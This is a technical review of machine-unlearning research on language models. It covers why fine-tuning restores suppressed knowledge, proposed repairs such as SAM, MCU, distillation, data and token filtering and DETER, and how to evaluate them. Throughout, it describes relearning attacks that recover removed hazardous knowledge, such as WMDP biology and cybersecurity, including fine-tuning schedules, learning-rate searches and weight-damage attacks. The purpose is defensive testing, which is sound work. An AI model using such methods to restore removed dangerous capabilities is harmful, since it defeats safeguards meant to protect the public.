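If a tester runs an attack three times and it fails each time, it could still succeed fairly often. Let $p$ be the probability that one run succeeds. The probability that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 63% for three runs, 45% for five and 7% for forty. An attacker can try again, so a defence that fails in one run out of five is broken for most purposes.

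An average over seeds can hide large differences between runs. In Rosati and colleagues' table, gradient difference at $5\times10^{-6}$ took 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that passed 60% after about 80 steps and one that never did and stopped at 510, in which case no run would have taken close to 223 steps. It would be clearer to report how many runs reached the threshold and how quickly the fastest one did.

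Unlearning also involves chance, and few papers repeat it. *Distance Is Not Enough* includes two RMU models that both unlearned 20 authors from the same one-billion-weight model. After the same pass over the retain set, one went from 0.056 to 0.291 and the other from 0.035 to 0.039. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If both models were unlearned with the same settings, testing only one model could give a very misleading picture of the method. Otherwise, small changes in the settings matter more than most comparisons allow for.

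Searching many settings can overstate recovery, because the best score is partly luck. If a model knows nothing and guesses on 157 four-option questions, its score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the highest of 36 independent scores would average about 32%. Deeb and Roger's control model reached a similar 31.2%. But many of their 36 scores came from successive passes of the same run, so the scores weren't independent, and luck probably accounts for only part of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

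This bias hardly matters when the best attack restores accuracy to 60% or 70%. But when a method does well and the result is near the floor, a few points gained by luck could change the ranking. The best methods in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, for example, scored between 26% and 37% after fine-tuning.

To avoid the bias, the tester can split the facts into three groups instead of two: one for fine-tuning, one for choosing the settings and the stopping point, and one for a single final measurement. A real attacker is in a similar position, because they know some of the answers and can use them to pick the best run, but can't check the answers they are trying to recover. Splitting the facts again leaves fewer for each purpose. If there are too few, the tester can instead put the control model through the same search and compare the two models' best scores.

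## Why suppressed knowledge returns and repairs made after training

A few dozen steps of fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a model took far longer to learn, so unlearning must leave much of the original training in place. Researchers have several explanations for why unlearning is so easy to undo. Most come with a repair, a different unlearning method that is still applied after training but is meant to hold up better under fine-tuning.

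### A thin change over intact abilities

Samyak Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities and leaves those abilities in place. Nearly all unlearning methods are forms of fine-tuning, so the same may be true of them. Shankar and colleagues similarly write that gradient ascent follows a new path instead of retracing the original training backwards, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

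The TOFU models that Yoon and colleagues tested are a clear case of suppressed knowledge, since they usually produced the right name when given the opening words of the answer.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity facts to reproduce the original model's internal activity on 80% of those facts. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, this raised accuracy on the other 20% from 25.2% to 58.6%, about the same as the original model's. The attack is useful as a diagnostic, though anyone who can run it already has the original model and doesn't need it. Correcting the representations of some facts also corrected the others, so gradient ascent had probably changed them all in much the same way.

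RMU and MLP Breaking did little better on their own in Xiao and colleagues' tests, even though they change the model's internal representations, which is the natural repair if the problem is that unlearning changes only the output. That explanation also gives no way to measure how shallow a change is. The next proposal tries to provide one.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that a model recovers easily when unlearning hasn't moved its weights far enough. They measure the $L_2$ distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

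$$\|\theta_u-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

They also test for *linear mode connectivity* between the two models. The tester mixes the weights in steps, $(1-a)\theta_0+a\theta_u$ for $a$ from 0 to 1, and measures each mixture's performance. The models are linearly connected if performance stays good all the way, but if it collapses partway, there is a *barrier* between them.

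In the image classifiers, a barrier separated the retrained reference model from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. A barrier also separated the original from the unlearned models that best resisted recovery, and these had moved further from it than most. The model unlearned with SCRUB had stayed close to the original, with no barrier between them, and it recovered its knowledge of the forgotten pictures almost completely.

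They then designed three methods to push the models apart:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retained pictures.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retained pictures while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) trains the model so that the midpoint between it and the original performs badly.

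The first two methods resisted recovery much better than earlier ones but reduced accuracy on ordinary test images. CBFT was less effective, although it created the largest barrier, and it moved the weights relatively little. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider the distance the weights move a more reliable predictor of resistance than the barrier.

The main comparison used one learning rate, $10^{-5}$, and ten passes over the data. Part of this test was easy for Weight Distortion to pass because the method itself ends with up to 100 passes over the retained pictures at the same learning rate. An attack that uses only those pictures is little more than ten extra passes of the same training. The runs that added 10 or 100 forgotten pictures are a better test. These experiments did not involve a language model. A related repair by Tran and Woo, which repeatedly mixes the weights with fresh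 random ones, slowed relearning in image classifiers but not in Stable Diffusion.

Distance from the original weights can't guarantee that knowledge has been removed. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change its outputs. The new weights would be far from the original ones, probably with a barrier in between, but the model would retain all its knowledge.

### Which weights moved

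*Distance Is Not Enough* proposes a predictor that depends on where the change falls. For each weight $W_{ij}$, which multiplies input $j$ of its layer, the tester measures how strong that input is on forget-set text ($x^f_j$) and on retained text ($x^r_j$). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight's importance for each kind of text is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j}$$

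The *forget-retain alignment gap* compares both with the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, $D_{ij}=(\Delta W_{ij})^2$:

$$\text{gap}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights. A large gap therefore means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forgotten text and left alone those that matter for other text. Calculating the gap takes about 25 seconds for a model with one billion weights, while the paper's shortest attack takes half an hour.

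The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so fine-tuning on retained text hardly changes a weight whose input is close to zero on that text. If unlearning suppressed a fact by changing such weights, that fine-tuning can't easily restore the fact. This argument is weaker if the attacker also has some of the forgotten text, because fine-tuning on it activates those inputs and can change the weights.

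The paper compares both predictors on 30 models that had unlearned TOFU authors, using one pass over the forget and retain sets together. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with how much better the models became at completing the forgotten answers. A value of −1 would mean that models with a higher predictor score always recovered less.

| Models | Distance | Gap | Distance, without the paper's own method | Gap, without the paper's own method |
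|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| Both sizes | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

Across all 30 models, the gap appears to predict recovery much better than distance does, mostly because it separates two groups of methods. The 12 pruned models have gaps tens to thousands of times larger than the others' and tended to recover less. The other 18 were unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or RMU. Among these, the paper's individual results give a rank correlation between gap and recovery of about +0.1, so the gap does not usefully predict which of them will recover. For distance the correlation is about +0.4, which has the wrong sign, perhaps because forgetting more authors both moves the weights further and leaves more to recover.

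The individual results also don't quite support the headline figures. For the smaller models, they give the same −0.56 for distance but about −0.7 for the gap, instead of −0.92. The paper acknowledges that the gap separates pruning from the other methods far better than it ranks the others.

Other results in the paper are stronger evidence against distance as the explanation. Two pruned models had moved almost equally far, 86.3 and 89.1. In one, an earlier method had removed neurons, and the model's score for completing forgotten answers rose by 0.173 after the attack. In the other, the paper's method had removed individual weights that mattered for the forgotten text, and the score rose by only 0.079. The second model had somewhat lower utility before the attack (0.483 against 0.539), so damage to the model may explain part of the difference.

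Mode connectivity predicted recovery less well than distance did. None of the 42 models tested, which were unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or the paper's own method, had a barrier, although they recovered very different amounts of knowledge.

The paper also added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B until it had moved nearly as far from the original model as the pruned version had. Its cybersecurity accuracy hardly changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fell slightly further after fine-tuning on retained data. A tester who looked only at distance and the lack of recovery would call the noisy model robust, even though it had never unlearned anything.

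A longer attack has undone the repair. After ten passes over the forget and retain sets, the pruned TOFU model had recovered most of the forgotten answers.

### Sharpness

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small change $\delta$ to the weights, chosen to do as much harm as possible. They train the model to withstand it:

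$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss is high when the model shows the forgotten knowledge, so the inner maximum is the attacker's best result within a distance $\rho$. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large model, but for small $\rho$ the loss is nearly linear, and the worst change points along its gradient:

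$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|_2}$$

This is the same calculation as in *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method that other researchers had developed to help models generalize. At each step, the program moves the weights by $\delta^*$, towards recovery, and computes the gradient of the forget loss there. It then returns to the starting weights and applies that gradient. Substituting $\delta^*$ into the forget loss shows what this achieves:

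$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*)\approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|_2$$

The added term penalises a steep forget loss. Where the loss is flat, an attacker's first fine-tuning steps achieve little because the gradient is small. TAR uses a similar idea but simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning, whereas SAM simulates a single small one. Neither method guarantees resistance to an attacker who fine-tunes further than it simulates.

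A small attack motivated the work. Fan and colleagues used NPO to make Zephyr-7B forget WMDP's biology material, but fine-tuning it for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 forget-set examples made it give harmful answers again. They report that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging the weights during training, consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE. The smoothing also helped against jailbreaks.

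Xiao and colleagues later tested SAM with a longer attack. They fine-tuned on 80% of the facts for 100 passes (30 for Years), averaged the score on the other 20% over neighbouring passes, and kept the best average. The table gives that score for several methods, with and without SAM or their own addition, MCU.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
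| NPO + SAM | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + SAM | 53.5 | 49.0 | 65.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 49.2 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |

SAM made almost no difference to NPO or RMU under this attack, so for those methods the repair failed in the longer test. It helped more when combined with CIR, which filters the weight updates. Adding SAM to RMU and CIR lowered the biology score from 47.6% to 33.0%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 63.7% to 57.2%, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect general damage to the model. With MLP Breaking and CIR, SAM beat MCU on cybersecurity with no loss on MMLU. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefit as limited and inconsistent, which is fair for the table as a whole but understates its benefit in combination with CIR.

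### Directions that recover first

Xiao and colleagues base their own explanation on the model's internal representations. They ran forget-set text through Llama-3.1-8B and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the representations vary most. A few *dominant* components accounted for most of the variation, and thousands of *minor* ones for the rest.

For each direction $v_k$, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning a later attack reversed:

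$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{\langle h_{\text{unlearned}}-h_{\text{attacked}},\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_{\text{unlearned}}-h_{\text{original}},\,v_k\rangle}$$

Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant components. The attack often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, and also when training used LoRA.

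They derive the pattern from a simplified model in which the network responds linearly to small weight changes. If the fine-tuning data vary along the same directions as the forget set, then after $T$ steps

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $c$ is a constant. Put in words, fine-tuning first restores the directions in which the texts differ most. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the first has recovered 99%, the second has recovered only about 4.5%. But the second will also reach 99% after 100 times as many steps, so this theorem describes a delay.

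Xiao and colleagues also suggest why minor components might never recover. If these components hold details specific to single texts, the gradients from different fine-tuning examples point in unrelated directions and cancel out. This is plausible for independent facts, but it assumes that the attack can restore a held-out fact only by rebuilding those details.

MCU (minor component unlearning) applies this idea by removing the dominant directions from each representation before computing the unlearning loss:

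$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average representation, and the other vectors are the leading components. The loss then mainly rewards changes in the remaining directions.

To test whether the choice of directions matters, the researchers added three versions of this step to MLP Breaking with CIR, each removing the same number of directions. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity facts was 31.6% with the leading directions removed, 36.9% with intermediate ones removed, 37.6% with random ones removed and 37.2% with none removed. This is good evidence that the leading directions matter more than the others. In another comparison, two models scored about 24% before the attack. Afterwards, the one with MCU scored 32.6% and the one without it scored 38.9%.

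This explanation seems incomplete, though. If changes in the dominant directions were the main reason for recovery, avoiding them should make the older methods robust too, but adding MCU to RMU alone barely helped on cybersecurity and biology (see the table). MCU lowered those scores by seven or eight points only when CIR was also used. MCU may have little effect without CIR because it restricts the loss but not the weight updates, which can still disturb the dominant directions.

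The biology results are also unstable. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 36.7% with two directions removed and 24.3% with four. The held-out set has only about 29 biology questions, and Xiao and colleagues chose how many directions to remove partly because that number gave low accuracy after the same fine-tuning attack.

A hundred passes is a long attack, but the paper describes only one schedule and no search over learning rates. The attack that matched the original model's internal activity was meant to be a harder test, but it recovered less from MCU than ordinary fine-tuning did, raising cybersecurity accuracy only from 25.8% to 28.7%. These results all come from the team that designed the method.

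### Updates that treat the weights as matrices

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, keep the usual losses and change how the program turns a gradient into a weight update. AdamW rescales each weight's update separately. But the weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient $G$, which the singular value decomposition splits into separate patterns:

$$G=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad \Delta W=-\eta\,UV^\top$$

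The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each pattern. The spectral update leaves it out, so weak patterns change the weights as much as strong ones. Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long, so Choi and colleagues approximate it with an existing optimiser (Muon, KLShampoo or SOAP).

In the relearning test, models were made to forget a tenth of TOFU and then fine-tuned on a random tenth of that forget set, about 40 questions. Their extraction strength was plotted throughout the fine-tuning and compared with that of a model trained only on the retain set. With gradient difference, NPO and RMU, the model unlearned with SOAP ended with lower extraction strength than the one unlearned with AdamW. Extraction strength rebounded especially sharply for RMU with AdamW, while for NPO with SOAP it stayed close to the retain-only model's throughout.

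This test is more informative than most tests of new methods because it includes the reference, which shows that the 40 questions taught a model little about the forgotten answers. But the attack was small, and the ordinary NPO model in *Distance Is Not Enough* also looked close to its reference until it was fine-tuned for longer. A larger and longer attack on the spectral models would show whether they resist recovery or only delay it.

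Choi and colleagues suggest that RMU with SOAP resists recovery better because it moves the representations of forget-set text further from the original ones. But they tuned the learning rate separately for each method. For RMU on the smaller model, they chose $2\times10^{-5}$ with SOAP and $10^{-5}$ with AdamW, so part of the benefit could come from larger steps.

The update may also help for the reason Xiao and colleagues give. A layer's gradient is built from the layer's inputs, so its strongest patterns tend to follow the dominant directions of those inputs. Giving every pattern the same strength would shift some of the weight change towards the minor directions. Choi and colleagues didn't measure this, but anyone with their models could calculate how the change is distributed across these directions and how much of it an attack reverses.

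### How the explanations fit together

These explanations are mostly compatible, and a simple model shows how. Suppose unlearning has moved the weights by $e_0$ along some direction, and the attacker's loss has curvature $\lambda$ there, meaning how steeply its slope changes. Xiao and colleagues use this model to explain why CIR works. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the displacement left after $T$ steps is

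$$e_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T e_0$$

For small steps, the time it takes to shrink the displacement to some small value $\varepsilon$ is therefore about

$$T\approx\frac{\ln(e_0/\varepsilon)}{\eta\lambda}$$

Recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the distance the weights moved. If $e_0$ is 100 times $\varepsilon$, moving ten times further makes recovery take 1.5 times as long, while moving in a direction with a tenth of the curvature makes it take ten times as long. This may be why distance predicts recovery so poorly without the direction in which the weights moved. CIR and MCU are meant to find directions that recover slowly, and the alignment gap is used to find weights that retained data can hardly change. SAM is instead meant to flatten the loss around the unlearned model.

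The calculation also depends on the attacker's optimiser. AdamW takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the gradient, so distance should matter more than the formula implies. Muon strengthens weak patterns in the attacker's gradient, as it does in unlearning, which could speed up recovery in the directions MCU relies on. Rosati and colleagues found Muon slower than AdamW against an older method, but that method wasn't designed to use those directions.

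An experiment could separate the explanations by moving several copies of a model the same distance from the original, in dominant, minor or random directions. The copies should also match in utility and in their scores on the forgotten facts. The tester would then fine-tune each copy on some of those facts and measure recall of the rest, repeating this with plain gradient descent, AdamW and Muon and searching over learning rates for each optimizer.

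- If distance is what matters, the copies should recover at about the same rate.
- If Xiao and colleagues are right, the copy changed in minor directions should recover most slowly under gradient descent and lose some of that advantage under Muon.
- If sharpness is what matters, the steepness of the forget loss before the attack should predict the order.

Xiao and colleagues' comparison of leading, middling and random directions comes closest to this, but it didn't match the distances or the starting scores.

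The tester should also keep training until the scores stop rising, and train a control model that never knew the facts for comparison. The formulas above all describe how quickly a change reverses, and a slow reversal can look like removal in a short test. If a copy's scores level off near the control's under every optimiser, the facts may be gone. If they keep climbing past the control's, the repair only delayed the facts' return.

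## Removal by training again: distillation, filtering and suppression during pretraining

The repairs in the last section all edit the original weights, so any of them can leave some of the knowledge in place. Other methods train new weights, starting from random numbers that hold no facts, so the new model can acquire forbidden knowledge only through training. Most of these methods control what the model learns during pretraining, but distillation can begin after a model is finished.

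### Copying outputs into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first asked how well a model's outputs show what it has lost. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and set out to remove its knowledge of Korean. They also trained a reference model of the same size on the English alone. Then they trained two "students" to match the reference's predictions on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

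Researchers call this kind of copying *distillation*. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability $p_T(v)$ to every token $v$ that might come next, and the student learns to bring its own probabilities $p_S(v)$ closer by minimising

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

This measure is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Both students scored very close to zero, so each behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen Korean.

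Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the students and the reference on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point, used the one that had recovered the most Korean. The student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the reference, while the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, using a model of 300 million weights that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

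The student that started from the bilingual weights matched the reference model's outputs almost perfectly but still retained its knowledge of Korean. A better loss function on the outputs is therefore unlikely to remove that knowledge.

In practice a developer has no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with teacher models that had been through unlearning. They used gradient difference, RMU or *maximum entropy*, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. They then distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student, using the original pretraining text, including the Korean. Every student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some came close to the reference model.

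This works because the student reads the Korean text but trains to match the teacher's predictions instead of the text itself. After maximum-entropy unlearning, those predictions contain almost no information about Korean, so the student learns little of the Korean that the teacher still holds in its weights but doesn't show in its outputs.

Any ability the teacher still shows can pass to the student, though. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved about 7% of the multiplication and division problems, against about 1% for the maximum-entropy teacher, and the RMU teacher's student was less resistant than the others. The RMU teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction had also fallen from 88% to 62%. It makes sense to test a teacher thoroughly with prompts before distilling it.

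### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Distilling into random weights took as many training steps as the original pretraining. To make it cheaper, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then using distillation to repair them. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the size normally used to start training, $\beta$ scales the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to give up. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from scratch. The distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of its teacher's performance on retained material, or after one pass over the pretraining data.

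More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, the models resisted relearning as well as models retrained without the forget set, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took. The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$.

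The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that number. With $\alpha=0.25$, the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha=0.35$ it fell to 37%, and with 0.6 to 25%, which is chance level, so they used 0.25. Distillation made the unlearned models more resistant to relearning, but it also reduced their utility, and the overall trade-off was about as good as with SAM or representation noising.

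They attribute this to limited compute and lack of access to Google's training data. That is plausible because, in the small experiments, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 required 20% to 35% of the pretraining text. For Gemma-2-2B, 20% would be 400 billion tokens. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

The same kind of damage is also useful as an attack. Some of the relearning runs on WMDP damaged the weights slightly ($\alpha=0.05$) before fine-tuning. Representation noising was less resistant to this attack than to others. Adding the damage step to a recovery test takes almost no extra work.

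### Leaving out the documents

If the pretraining data never includes the forbidden text, the model has nothing to unlearn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to drop. This stage used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, including harmless biology.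 They still saw no drop in the model's general abilities.

The attack fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology forget set for two passes (about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training by circuit breaking, which reroutes a model's internal activity on forbidden text.

Since the fine-tuning text teaches the forbidden subject, this attack measures how much training it takes to learn the subject. The subject may take less training than it did in these runs, because they all used the same learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$. At $3\times10^{-5}$, Rosati and colleagues raised the accuracy of a model trained on filtered data above 60% on WMDP's biology questions in about 126 steps.

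Part of that disagreement may come from the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology set. They dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it gave to each answer on its own. A model that has only become better at guessing from the options would gain less on these tests than on the full set.

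Fine-tuning on WikiText, which is mostly about subjects other than biology, quickly restored the circuit-breaking models' biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the more useful comparison for a recovery test because the fine-tuning text taught neither kind of model the answers.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using the knowledge when it appears in the prompt, where a search tool could put it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

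### Leaving out single tokens

Dropping whole documents also discards useful text. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages, and removing every such page would have lost a lot of English. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

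A classifier marks the medical tokens, and the training program then handles them in one of two ways. With *loss masking*, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, the program replaces each marked token in the input with a placeholder.

In the largest model, removal raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

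Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed until their loss matched the unfiltered model's, choosing the fastest learning rate for each. Relative to RMU, the 1.8-billion-weight models needed these amounts of text:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

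Removal probably does better than masking because a model that reads medical words as context still learns something about how they are used. The small gap between document filtering and RMU is surprising, because in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models, relearning biology took more than six times as many tokens after filtering as after RMU.

Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more tokens, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

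### Keeping the topic in separate weights

Shilov and colleagues designed *selective gradient masking* for cases in which the labels miss some of the forbidden text. The method keeps forbidden text in the training data but is meant to confine what the model learns from it to a few weights, which the developer can delete later.

In their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. The program treats three kinds of text differently:

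- On articles labelled as biology, it calculates the gradient as usual but updates only the reserved weights.
- On a tenth of the other articles, it sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the model learns to work without them.
- On everything else, it trains all the weights normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

Biology text that the labels missed falls into the last group, so what the model learns from it could be stored anywhere. Much of it seems to go to the reserved weights, since they already store knowledge of the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller bilingual model from which they wanted to remove Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the number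 left unlabelled.

In the relearning test on Wikipedia, the masked model needed 92 million biology tokens to match the loss of a model trained on everything, as many as the model trained with the strictest filter and seven times as many as the RMU model. The masked model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, and a worse model might learn more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were about as bad at general text as the masked model, and then fine-tuned them. The masked model still took about as long as the one filtered for biology alone, but its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only hidden.

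### Suppressing the topic during pretraining

Filtering gives a model no training signal about the forbidden topic, so adding a negative signal might work better. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false information about biology into the last phase of training and found no clear benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with gradient ascent in *DETER*.

The method first removes the most strongly medical documents from the pretraining text until 20% of the tokens are gone, then pretrains the model on the rest. After every 50 training steps, it takes one gradient-ascent step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, with a learning rate three to five times the current one. Gradient ascent normally ruins a model, but the 50 steps of ordinary training that follow each ascent step can repair the damage.

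The program also keeps separate running averages of the gradients for the two kinds of step. When Glarou and Jaggi shared the averages in a small model, suppression looked far stronger before fine-tuning, raising the loss on PubMed text by 10.99 rather than 0.47. But the two versions took about the same amount of fine-tuning to undo, so a high loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well suppression resists it. Sharing the averages also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

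The main test, the same as Rathi and Radford's, is to fine-tune on PubMed until the loss matches that of an unfiltered model with no fine-tuning. The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. General loss is measured before fine-tuning, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to filtering | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 | −0.02 |
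| RMU, applied after filtering | 0.15 million | 1.5 | +0.06 |
| Token filtering (removal) | 0.23 million | 2.2 | +0.06 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | +0.01 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Timing seems essential. In a model with 521 million weights, recovering the knowledge took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning after DETER as after filtering alone, but only 1.06 times as much when gradient ascent was applied to the same documents after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so it is unclear how much these ratios would vary between runs.

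### What 0.10 million tokens can teach

The filtered model matched the unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens, about 50 passages of 2,048 tokens each. At 20 passages per fine-tuning step, this took two or three steps. Something other than medical knowledge must have lowered the loss, because a model can't learn medicine from so little text and a filtered model has no hidden medical knowledge to recover.

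The most likely explanation is that the filtered model learned the style of medical papers. These papers have standard headings, stock phrases and a particular way of reporting statistics, which a model can pick up quickly. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it could close that gap by learning the style, without learning any new medical facts.

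Glarou and Jaggi's results can be used to check this, because they also measured *task loss*, the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer to medical exam and health questions. The next table shows task loss for the models with 521 million weights, before fine-tuning and when each one matched the unfiltered model on PubMed. The last column gives the same measure for questions on other subjects. All values are relative to the unfiltered model, so zero means equal performance.

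| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Medical questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 → 1.54 | 0.06 → 0.15 |
| RMU, applied after filtering | 0.16 million | 5.35 → 1.63 | 0.24 → 0.16 |
| Token filtering (removal) | 0.18 million | 2.64 → 2.34 | 0.15 → 0.31 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | 5.33 → 2.32 | 0.28 → 0.71 |

The filtered model became slightly worse at medical questions while its PubMed loss was catching up. A difference of 1.54 means that it gave each token of a correct answer roughly a fifth of the probability the unfiltered model did. Reaching the same PubMed loss therefore doesn't show that the filtered model has the same medical knowledge, and 0.10 million tokens is not the amount of training needed to acquire it.

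During fine-tuning, the RMU model's task loss fell almost to the filtered model's level, then stopped falling. Fine-tuning had undone RMU's edit, but the model had little medical knowledge to recover because Glarou and Jaggi had applied RMU to an already filtered model. This is a fair comparison of defences, but it can't show how well RMU suppresses medical knowledge in a model that has learned it.

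DETER's lead also looks smaller on the medical questions. After 1.58 million tokens of fine-tuning, much of the suppression was gone, and the DETER model did no worse on these questions than the token-filtered model did after 0.18 million. It had also become noticeably worse at other subjects, so part of its remaining deficit on medical questions may be general damage. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 8 million tokens for this model size and 16 million for the largest. At the end, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but was level with the token-filtered model at both sizes. DETER's twentyfold advantage holds for PubMed loss, but these curves don't support a similar figure for medical knowledge.

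Style may also explain why the filtered models in Shilov and colleagues' test needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach parity. They had trained on Wikipedia, which was also the source of the biology test articles, so they had little new style to learn and had to catch up by learning biology. The two experiments differ in other ways, but Shilov and colleagues' models needed several hundred times as many tokens.

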